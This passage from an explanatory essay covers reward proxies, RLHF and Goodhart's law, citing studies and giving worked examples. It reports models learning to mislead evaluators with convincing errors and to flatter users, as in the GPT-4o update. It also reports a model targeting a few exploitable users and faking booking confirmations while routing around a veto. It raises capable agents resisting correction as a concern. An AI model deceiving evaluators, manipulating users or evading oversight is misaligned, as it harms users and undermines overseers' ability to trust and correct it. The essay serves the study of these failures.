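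Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase in accepted errors doesn't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong. Without this restriction, people could miss a larger share of errors because an improved model had stopped making obvious mistakes and had only subtle ones left. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase either, because on the programming task evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

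When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem seems to lie in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment used small models with about seven billion parameters, and few people can read a 5,000-token passage properly in three minutes. Reviewers with more time might do much better. But many people who approve an AI system's work spend less than three minutes on it, and current models can write far more convincing arguments.

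*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect on other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. The model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements on a benchmark of marketplace conversations. The benchmark measures the model's language, not how often people were wrong, so the result supports Wen's explanation but doesn't replicate Wen's test.

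### Feedback from users

Companies can also train on feedback from ordinary users, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. This feedback is free and plentiful. But users, unlike paid annotators, reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation, so a model can learn to treat different users differently.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with users simulated by other language models. The simulated users had therapy-like conversations with the model, asked for help with bookings, sought advice on risky choices, and discussed political questions. In each round, the model talked to these users, received positive or negative feedback, and was retrained on it. The researchers designed the users to have exploitable weaknesses, such as rewarding a chatbot for endorsing a harmful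 habit. The model started with ordinary safety training and behaved well at first, except in some of its advice on risky choices. Within a few rounds, it reliably gave harmful answers that earned good feedback, including false reports that a booking had succeeded.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users exploitable. The model learned to recognise these users from the information it had about them and gave harmful answers only to them. Training did not push it to change its behaviour towards the other 98 per cent, since good answers already earned good feedback from them.

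Reviewers who read only a sample of conversations can easily miss this behaviour. If 2 per cent of users are affected, someone who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has about a 67 per cent chance of seeing none from those users. Standard tests didn't help much either, because scores on benchmarks for toxicity and for *sycophancy* (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily) often hardly changed after the harmful training. When 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

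Williams and colleagues also tried a veto during training, in which another language model removed conversations it considered harmful before the next round. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the system shifted from falsely reporting success to trying to talk users out of booking, which the veto model was less likely to catch. The system adapted to the veto because the veto helped determine which conversations it was trained on.

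All the users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The results show what a model can learn in training if there are real users like the simulated ones. The strength of the effect in a commercial model would depend on how much weight user feedback has relative to other training signals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

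The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

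Before the release, experienced OpenAI staff spent time talking to the model, as they do with each new model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The automated evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

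The developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over those vibe checks. The user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which answers users prefer, and it had just trained the model on ratings of the same kind. It could therefore expect a good result whether the model had become more helpful or merely more agreeable.

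The new reward didn't include the testers' opinions, which may be why they noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings. This is limited evidence for relying on testers' impressions, though, because OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If that happens often, always acting on their impressions would block many good releases.

After monitoring the release and user feedback for two days, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people could have used the faulty version. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a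 launch even when user trials look good.

### When the system argues its own case

Many reviewers read an AI system's explanation of its work before approving it, so it matters how persuasive such explanations can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In conversations about political issues, AI shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

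The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This fits earlier experiments summarised in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), in which rich factual content did more to persuade people than personalisation or a larger model.

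When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Short explanations may therefore give reviewers some protection, though the limited AI was still as persuasive as the best people in the study.

The effects mostly wore off. Among participants questioned again five to ten months later, the average shift caused by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This does little to protect a reviewer's judgment, because reviewers usually decide within minutes of reading the explanation.

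In these experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the results don't show that RLHF makes models persuasive. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that RLHF does, but offers no measurements. The participants in the experiments were volunteers discussing public policy. A professional reviewer with the duty and the tools to check the facts might resist persuasion better.

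### Can fresh feedback correct earlier errors?

Defenders of RLHF can reply that human feedback has made models much more useful, and that if a model learns to exploit a mistake, people can notice and correct it in the next round of feedback.

There is good evidence that training on human feedback is useful. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons to nearly match the results of training on the true score. In one driving game, human feedback worked better than the score because people rewarded early progress that the score did not count. *Ethics and Persuasion* credits RLHF with the marked improvement in usability that came with ChatGPT. OpenAI still considers user ratings useful after the GPT-4o episode, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

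Fresh feedback also corrects some errors. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons collected at the start of training, a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Comparisons collected throughout training prevented this kind of failure. However, the comparisons in this test came from a program that always answered according to the true score. The test shows that new, correct feedback can repair a reward model that has learned its judges' preferences incorrectly, but it can't show what happens when the judges are wrong.

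When evaluators reward harmful behaviour or errors, more feedback may make matters worse. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback on the latest version of their model in every round, and the harmful behaviour kept growing because the simulated users rewarded it. The evaluators in Wen's experiment misjudged the models more often after training, so adding their new judgements to the training data would have rewarded more of the convincing errors.

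What helped in these cases was better information. The robot's evaluators needed lines that showed depth, and Wen's models misled people less when the researchers rewarded true correctness. That was possible only because the researchers had chosen questions with known answers. For most work that people want from AI, nobody has an answer key, which is why researchers are trying to help people judge better, for instance with AI-written critiques. (How quickly approval and quality drift apart also depends on how hard developers optimise the reward.)

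OpenAI's promise to let testers block a release could also help, because the testers' impressions are separate from the ratings used in training. That advantage would be lost if OpenAI trained later models on those impressions too. A model might then learn to feel right to the testers even when something was wrong, and OpenAI would need other people or other evidence to detect the problem.

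## How much depends on how hard the proxy is optimised?

An imperfect proxy can be worth optimising up to a point. To say where that point lies, researchers need to measure how far optimisation has moved a system from where it started. For language models, they usually use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Each answer the trained model gives has one probability under that model and another under the starting model. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over all the trained model's answers.

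If training has changed nothing, the divergence is zero. If the starting model gave two answers equally often and the trained model always gives one of them, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the trained model always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in 1,000 times, it is about 6.9. The divergence measures how much the behaviour has changed, whether or not the change is an improvement.

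### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true score as this distance grows. They compared two ways of raising a reward model's score. In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, which gives a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model itself, step by step. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model scores zero, the true score approximately follows these curves:

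- *d*(*a* − *b d*) for best-of-n selection
- *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here *a* and *b* are positive numbers that depend on the method and the reward model. A larger *a* means greater gains, and a larger *b* means an earlier decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The "true" score came from a reward model with six billion parameters, which stood in for human judges because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. Other reward models, most of them far smaller, were trained on its labels for pairs of answers and served as proxies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it used GPT-4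 to judge the answers. Neither result includes the errors that people make when an answer merely looks right. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

### A peak that the proxy does not show

Suppose that best-of-n selection has invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25. The true score is then *d* − 0.25*d*², which peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 and returns to zero when *d* is 4. A *d* of 2 means choosing the best of about 148 answers, since ln 148 − 147/148 is about 4.

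The table compares this case with one in which *b* is only 0.1. The proxy score is 1.2*d* in both cases, because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*.

| Answers compared | *d* | Proxy score | True score if *b* = 0.25 | True score if *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
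| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 2.10 |
| 24 million | 4 | 4.8 | 0 | 2.40 |

The proxy score shows the same steady improvement in both cases, even though the developers should have stopped at 148 answers in one and could still gain by going beyond 24 million in the other. A reviewer needs some measurement of the true score to tell which case applies.

Stopping a little early loses little, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak. With *b* at 0.25, the best of 16 answers already achieves 90 per cent of the maximum. Optimising far too hard wastes a great deal of effort, since the best of 22,000 answers is no better than the best of six.

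### What moves the peak

Better reward models allow more optimisation. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores and less overoptimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the size of the optimised model from 1.2 billion to six billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which its true score peaked.

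In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Developers should therefore let the KL divergence grow only as fast as that logarithm. This is slow, since ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 to the logarithm.

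Their theory assumes that the true scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The formula fitted the results of experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. A large model again supplied the judgements, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds for human preferences.

Many developers subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward to discourage a model from moving too far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier. At any given KL divergence, the penalised model scored no better than one trained without the penalty. They warn that other training settings might give a different result. If the finding holds, developers who use a penalty still have to find out where the true score peaks.

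New feedback can also move the peak. If developers divide the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds and train a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula implies an extra gain of *b d* ln *k*. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, that the distances sum to *d*, and that the new judgements are as good as the old ones. The last assumption did not hold for Wen's evaluators, who misjudged more answers after the model was trained.

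### Why more of the proxy can mean less of the goal

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the peak geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. All possible policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward is a direction in the same space. Maximising a reward means going as far as possible in its direction without leaving the solid. If the angle between M and G is less than 90 degrees, moving towards a higher M will almost always raise G at first. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, however, it can raise M further only by moving along that face, which may lower G.

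The video service example can be simplified to two dimensions. Suppose the service makes *x* documentaries and *y* quarrel shows. A documentary costs two units of money, a quarrel show costs one, and the service has three units to spend. Watch time M is *x* + *y*, and the value to viewers G is 2*x* − *y*. The directions in which M and G increase fastest are about 72 degrees apart.

The most direct way to raise M is to add both kinds of programme equally until the money runs out, which happens at one of each. M is then 2 and G is 1. The service can now raise M only by replacing the documentary with two more quarrel shows, which raises M to 3 and lowers G to −3.

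Karwowski and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule and prove that it avoids such a fall. A guarantee of this kind requires developers to know an upper limit, *θ*, on the angle between M and G. A step at an angle *φ* to M is then at an angle of at most *φ* + *θ* to G, and it can't lower G if that sum is 90 degrees or less. So developers should stop once *φ* exceeds 90 degrees minus *θ*.

In the example, the step that replaces the documentary is at about 72 degrees to M. Developers who know that *θ* is 72 degrees will accept only steps within 18 degrees of M, so they stop while G is still 1. If they wrongly believe that *θ* is at most 10 degrees, they will accept any step within 80 degrees of M, including this one, and end with G at −3. A very cautious estimate of *θ* would make them stop optimising even a good proxy almost at once. They can't determine *θ* from data about M alone, because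 it also depends on G.

In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, G rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The experiments used small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often real systems fail. It does show that this pattern is common but not inevitable.

### Rare but very large errors

How hard a proxy can safely be optimised also depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose M and G have a correlation of 0.99 across all options. If G and the error are both normally distributed, a formula from El-Mhamdi and Hoang implies that M remains a useful guide until someone selects roughly the top one in 50 billion. If the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning very large errors are much more common, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit for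 heavy-tailed errors is about the top half.

The difference comes from what most likely causes an extremely high M. When large errors are very improbable, an option with an extremely high M probably has a high G as well. When errors have a heavier tail than G, an extremely high M is almost certainly due to a very large error, so a reviewer can infer almost nothing about G from it.

As long as the errors are independent of G, the expected result is still no worse than choosing at random. It can be worse if the largest errors tend to occur where G is low. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which G falls towards its lowest possible value as M rises. Making the tail of the error somewhat lighter in this example makes G fall faster, so to judge the danger, developers need to know where the errors occur as well as how large they are. On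 the video service, the proxy might greatly overstate the value of a hoax that has very little.

Heavy tails can also make a KL penalty ineffective. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise a 2024 result known as "Catastrophic Goodhart". If the proxy score has a heavy tail, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy score, a small KL penalty and a low true score.

A made-up example shows how this is possible. Suppose the starting model gives an absurd answer once in a trillion times, and the reward model gives that answer a score of one million. A new model gives that answer once in 1,000 times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score is about 1,000, but its KL divergence is about 0.02, a tenth of the divergence from choosing the better of two answers. The average true score has hardly improved, because 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before.

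If the proxy scores followed a standard normal distribution, an answer with a score of a million would be so improbable at the start that the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 500 million, and the penalty would prevent it. Developers could also block this route by capping the score, though a capped score can still be wrong.

### When optimisation does little harm

Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "benign" when M becomes less and less informative but G still rises towards its maximum. This happens when G and the error are normally distributed and G has the larger variance. Suppose G has a variance of 2 and the independent error has a variance of 1. However far the optimisation goes, G then rises by two thirds of a unit on average for each extra unit of M, so optimising the proxy is still worthwhile even though it exaggerates the gain in G.

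The result is better still if G has the heavy tail and the errors stay small, because an option with an exceptionally high M then usually has an exceptionally high G. Measuring a program's speed might be an example, if speed is really what people want, because timing errors are small and some programs are many times faster than others.

These conditions don't describe the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested. If small, independent, normal errors had been the only problem, the true score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from, which is the extremal variant described earlier. Even so, the first part of their curves supports the optimistic view, because moderate optimisation of a flawed reward model gave better results than none, and better data extended the range in which this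 was true. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for models that can.

### Quantilisers: a limit on every action

Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisers*, the systems mentioned earlier that choose at random from the top fraction *f* of trusted actions, in a 2016 paper. A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/*f* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Its average harm is therefore at most 1/*f* times that of the trusted actions, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. This limit on harm is similar to the earlier limit on how far M overstates G.

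Suppose one trusted action in 10,000 is a disaster. Choosing from the top 1 per cent limits the chance of disaster to 1 per cent per decision. Choosing from the top 0.01 per cent gives no protection, because every action in that group could be a disaster. Even a 1 per cent risk per decision gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent decisions.

This limit applies to each action, whereas a KL penalty limits only an average. The model that gave the absurd answer once in 1,000 times had made it a billion times as likely. A quantiliser with *f* at 1 per cent could make it at most 100 times as likely, so it would appear at most once in ten billion times. Best-of-100 selection has the same limit, since 100 attempts can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely, but reinforcement learning has no such limit built in.

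Human behaviour is an obvious source for the trusted distribution, but actions that are harmless when people take them occasionally may do much more damage when a program takes them thousands of times a day.

### Arguments for a general limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. They say that training never makes a model satisfy its objective perfectly, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are all finite, and that the specification problem leaves the objective itself incomplete. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, developers can't distinguish them from the kind that lead to failure under strong optimisation, or predict the point at which failure will occur. They add that a capable agent pursuing almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and resist correction, so optimising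 past that point could mean an irreversible loss of control.

The claim that nobody can calculate the breaking point in advance fits the example with two values of *b*. But the claim doesn't imply that the breaking point is near or that harm is the normal result, and the many benign cases count against assuming either. The argument is strongest for systems whose first serious failure would be irreversible. With a summarising program, by contrast, developers can go past the peak, notice the decline and return to an earlier version.

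In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical argument about objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that produce them. In their model, a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world is harmless, because doing great damage takes skill. A highly capable agent with a fixed objective does worse than such a policy unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. One reason is that most particular outcomes are unattainable, so the objective has to identify a great many acceptable alternatives. They suggest that, for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might need to include millions or billions of outcomes.

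The main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. An extended version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People's preferences surely have more structure than that, so the real requirement could be much smaller. The theorem also covers only objectives that designers fix in advance. (If people can correct the objective during use, the speed of optimisation matters too.)

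Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call "Goldilocks' law". Under mild conditions, any information about what people want, however little, is enough for some proxy to improve on the harmless starting policy at some level of optimisation. This supports limited optimisation over both extremes, but it doesn't give developers a way to find the right level.

### Training against many plausible proxies

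Developers can train a system to do well under many proxies instead of limiting how hard it optimises one. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward that has a given correlation *r* with the proxy when the system follows a trusted reference policy. They train the system to maximise its result under the worst of these rewards. A policy that exploits a peculiarity of one proxy will do badly because some other reward in the set penalises it.

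Their method comes with a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let *m* be the new policy's average gain on the proxy. The true improvement is then at least

*r m* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *m*²),

where *χ*² is another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the reference. Suppose *m* is 1 and *χ*² is 2. With *r* at 0.9, the true improvement is at least 0.46. With *r* at 0.5, the formula gives −0.37, so the policy might be worse than the reference. The guarantee is positive only if *r* is above about 0.71.

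The *χ*² measure increases far more than the KL divergence when a policy makes a very rare action common. For the model with the absurd answer, *χ*² is about a million and the KL divergence is 0.02. Liu and colleagues found that, in five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case results than policies from an earlier method that penalised *χ*² but relied on a single proxy.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, so *r* must be right. Like the angle in the geometric rule, *r* is a fact about the goal that somebody has to measure. The guarantee also requires the new policy to stay within situations that the reference policy visits, because the correlation contains no information about any others. A system that people want to use for discoveries may have to go outside those situations.

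### Measuring the goal and deciding when to stop

People can supply some of this missing information by judging G directly on a random sample of results. If they judge 100 results from the reference policy and find a correlation of 0.7 between their judgements and the proxy, the true correlation probably lies between about 0.58 and 0.79. In the example above, that range is too wide to tell whether the new policy is an improvement. Developers could then collect more judgements or keep the new policy closer to the reference.

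Samples can also show when to stop optimising. In the invented case with its peak at *d* = 2, suppose the true scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 1. If people score 100 random answers at *d* = 2 and another 100 at *d* = 3, the second group will have the lower average about 96 times in 100. If the second group comes from *d* = 2.5 instead, it will have the lower average only about 67 times in 100, but the average true score there is just 0.06 below the peak. The developers therefore don't need to find the exact peak, and a few hundred careful judgements take far less work than approving every action.

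An ordinary approver judges only the system's current behaviour and has no earlier results to compare it with. The same person could contribute much more by judging random samples from several stages of training under the same conditions. As with a veto, the judgements must not be used in the reward, and the judges need more time or better evidence than Wen's evaluators had. Otherwise, the measured score can keep rising after the true score starts to fall.

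Random samples can easily miss rare disasters, just as they can miss a small group of exploitable users. In such cases, people have to limit the optimisation beforehand, for instance by choosing the trusted actions and the fraction *f* for a quantiliser. If a single failure would be irreversible, they have to set this limit without having seen where the decline begins.

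## Does rejecting actions or revising the objective repair the specification?

Developers who stop optimising at the right moment avoid the worst effects of a flawed proxy, but neither stopping nor rejecting an action repairs the proxy. Revising the objective can, but only as far as the people revising it understand what the old one left out.

### What a veto leaves in place

Suppose the video service's system ranks possible changes by the minutes of viewing they would add per person.

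| Possible change | Extra minutes | Good for viewers? |
|---|---|---|
| Promote hoaxes about vaccines | 6.0 | No |
| Promote hoaxes about cancer cures | 5.9 | No |
| Promote videos that hint at a vaccine cover-up | 5.8 | No |
| Promote friendly interviews with believers | 5.6 | No |
| Promote cooking lessons | 1.0 | Yes |

If the editor rejects the first change, the system proposes the second. If the editor bans all medical hoaxes, the system proposes the third, which never states anything false. Changes similar to the first score well on watch time for the same reason, so the system's next proposal will usually resemble the last one. A real catalogue could contain thousands of variants that rank above the cooking lessons.

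Yudkowsky calls this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI system whose objective is to make people happy. Its programmers notice that it plans to give people heroin, so they add a penalty for that. The system then changes its plan just enough to avoid each new penalty. It turns to cocaine, and then to research on a drug that isn't on the banned list. When the programmers penalise every drug the system might administer, it plans to build a separate machine to administer them, then to pay people to do so, and finally to advertise heroin so that people will take it voluntarily.

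The problem doesn't arise everywhere. In noughts and crosses, programmers can check every square and be sure they have blocked all the moves they dislike. Chess has too many positions for that, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning. A video service meets the three conditions that, according to Arbital, together create the problem: the system searches for whatever serves its objective, its options are too varied to list, and nobody can define the goal precisely.

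The heroin story is a thought experiment, but milder versions have occurred. The coding agent switched to another method after several refusals, and the booking model began talking users out of booking when a veto removed its false booking reports from training.

In a comment on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, doubts that anyone will build a system that maximises one explicit quantity minus a list of exceptions, an approach he says "looks totally doomed". He expects sensible people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky replies that even systems designed around human approval will probably end up maximising something over a large range of options. Christiano may be right about future research, but a watch-time ranking reviewed by an editor already has the design he dismisses, with the editor's refusals as the exceptions.

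Arbital recommends allowing only strategies that people have approved, rather than everything they haven't banned. This blocks the cover-up videos without anyone having to think of them, but it also blocks good ideas that nobody has thought of yet.

### What a rejection can teach

Engineers can also use a rejection to revise the objective, because it gives them evidence about the goal. Suppose they consider two descriptions of G equally likely. Either viewers benefit equally from every minute they watch, or hoaxes harm them. The editor would have a 10 per cent chance of rejecting the vaccine change if the first description were right, and a 90 per cent chance if the second were. One rejection therefore raises the probability of the second description from 50 to 90 per cent. If the engineers then subtract minutes spent on hoaxes from M, every hoax in the catalogue drops in the ranking, including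 those the editor has never seen.

The more predictable a reviewer's decision is, the less information it carries. A fair coin toss carries one bit. If a reviewer approves 97 per cent of requests, each decision carries at most 0.19 bits on average. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, so its developers could learn more from those decisions, up to 0.96 bits each, if someone recorded the reasons.

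A rejection without reasons is often ambiguous, since the editor may have disliked the topic, the tone or the timing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that ambiguity can remain even if the person never makes a mistake. If the same action is best under two goals, a system that observes it can't become certain which goal is right. Suppose two goals are equally likely. A rejection is the only correct response under the first goal, but one of two equally good responses under the second. Seeing a rejection then raises the first goal's probability to only two thirds.

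Engineers still have to work out why a reviewer rejected an action. If they only trained the system to get approval, the proxy would have the same blind spots as the reviewer.

### When a proxy omits something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show when an incomplete objective causes harm. The state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s_L*), and more of any attribute increases G. Resources are limited, so only states with *K*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *K* also increases with every attribute. Each attribute *sᵢ* has a minimum value, *bᵢ*. The proxy M includes only some of the attributes. The system changes the world gradually and eventually pushes M as high as the resources allow.

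They prove two main results about what happens if nobody intervenes:

- If the system settles at a final state, every attribute *k* that M omits has fallen to its minimum, *b_k*.
- Suppose that, for every level *u*, the states with *K*(*s*) ≤ 0 and G(*s*) ≥ *u* form a compact set, which roughly means that none of the attributes can go to infinity within it. Then for any *u* and any incomplete proxy, G ends up at *u* or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the sets are not all compact, this guarantee fails.

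The first result holds because the system could otherwise take a little more from an omitted attribute and use it to raise M. The second holds for a similar reason. Among the possible states with G of at least *u*, one has the highest M. Any state with a higher M must have G below *u*, and the system can always reach such a state by sacrificing more of an omitted attribute.

The compactness condition is mostly about diminishing returns. It holds, for example, if each increase in an attribute adds less value than the last, relative to the resources it uses. At some point, more advertising revenue is no longer worth what the service gives up to get it.

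### Many small approvals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a service that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). G is A + B + C + D, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers use A + B as the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. In this example, any other pair of attributes would also eventually make a harmful proxy.

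Suppose A and B start at 3 and the system always raises them together, taking equally from C and D. The table shows some points along the way.

| A and B | C and D | Proxy, M | Goal, G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.40 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.6 | 2.54 | 13.2 | 18.3 |
| 6.7 | 2.26 | 13.4 | 17.9 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

G can't exceed 20 with these resources, so the system reaches the best possible state halfway through and then leaves it. If C and D can't fall below zero, G stops falling at 14.1, well below its starting value. When attributes can keep falling, the second theorem allows unlimited loss.

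Now suppose a reviewer must approve every increase of 0.1 in A and B but notices a loss only if a single step lowers G by more than 0.3. The first 20 steps raise G. The next 16 lower it, but none by more than 0.3, so the reviewer approves them all. The reviewer rejects the 37th step, which would lower G by 0.35. By then G is 18.3, so the service is worse off than before the first approval, even though the reviewer has rejected every loss they could notice.

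The objection may not even prevent the loss. If the system raises A by 0.1 and then B by 0.1 in a separate request, the losses are 0.17 and 0.19, and the reviewer approves both. Steps of 0.05 are worse, because the same reviewer doesn't object until G has fallen to 17.2. Small steps make a gradual decline harder to see, although engineers often recommend them because they are easy to reverse.

It would help a great deal if the reviewer compared each proposal with the best earlier state instead of the current one. The reviewer would then refuse to let A and B rise from 5.7 to 5.8, and G would stay at 19.8. To make this comparison possible, the service has to keep good records of its earlier states, including the attributes that M omits.

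### Revising the proxy along the way

In a second version of the model, a person reviews the results at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. In the worst case, this doesn't help, because the system might gain a tiny amount of a listed attribute while destroying a huge amount of an omitted one before the next review. Someone who wants to guard against every possible system should therefore switch it off at once, with no gain or loss.

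The result improves if the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for a listed one. The person can then choose the proxy by asking how much G each attribute would add for the resources it uses, a quantity that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call its *sensitivity*:

(∂G/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*K*/∂*sᵢ*).

If the proxy lists the attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as G does, any increase in M near the current state also increases G. If the system also moves slowly enough to stay near that state until the next review, the person can repeat the procedure and G is guaranteed to increase each time. The gains stop when the listed attributes matter no more than the most important omitted one.

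In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value, so the scarcest attributes matter most. At the start these are A and B, so the designers' proxy was right at first. It became wrong because the system succeeded in raising it. When A and B reach 5, all four sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the system. If the system has already raised A and B to 6.6, the person can change the proxy to C + D, and G will rise again.

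Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider systems that leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in M is then a gain in G. If the person also keeps revising the proxy to pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one, the process converges on the best possible state. In the example, two revisions are enough. The system first trades C for A until both are 5, then D for B in the same way, and G reaches 20. But they acknowledge that it is difficult to build a system that leaves a large number of unlisted things unchanged.

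### How realistic the conditions are

The person revising the proxy must know which attributes currently matter most. This is easier than writing down the whole goal, but it still requires some knowledge of the attributes that were too hard to measure. In the health care case, researchers had to compare many patients' records to discover that the predicted variable needed changing.

Efficiency is a strong assumption too. If M doesn't include community well-being, nothing in M discourages a system from damaging it for no benefit. Competition for a viewer's limited time may make real rankings roughly efficient in some respects, since showing one video means not showing another, but it doesn't ensure efficiency with respect to side effects like quarrels between users.

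Whether changes are slow relative to review depends on what the reviewer can reverse. OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update within days, but it couldn't undo the conversations people had already had with the model.

Finally, the person has to keep the power to revise. People who benefit from the existing proxy may resist changing it. Cigna's list, for instance, saved the company money, which is a reason to keep using it. A capable system might also resist. The model also assumes one person with a settled view of G, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave disagreements between people and limits on human rationality to later work.

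### Treating the proxy as evidence

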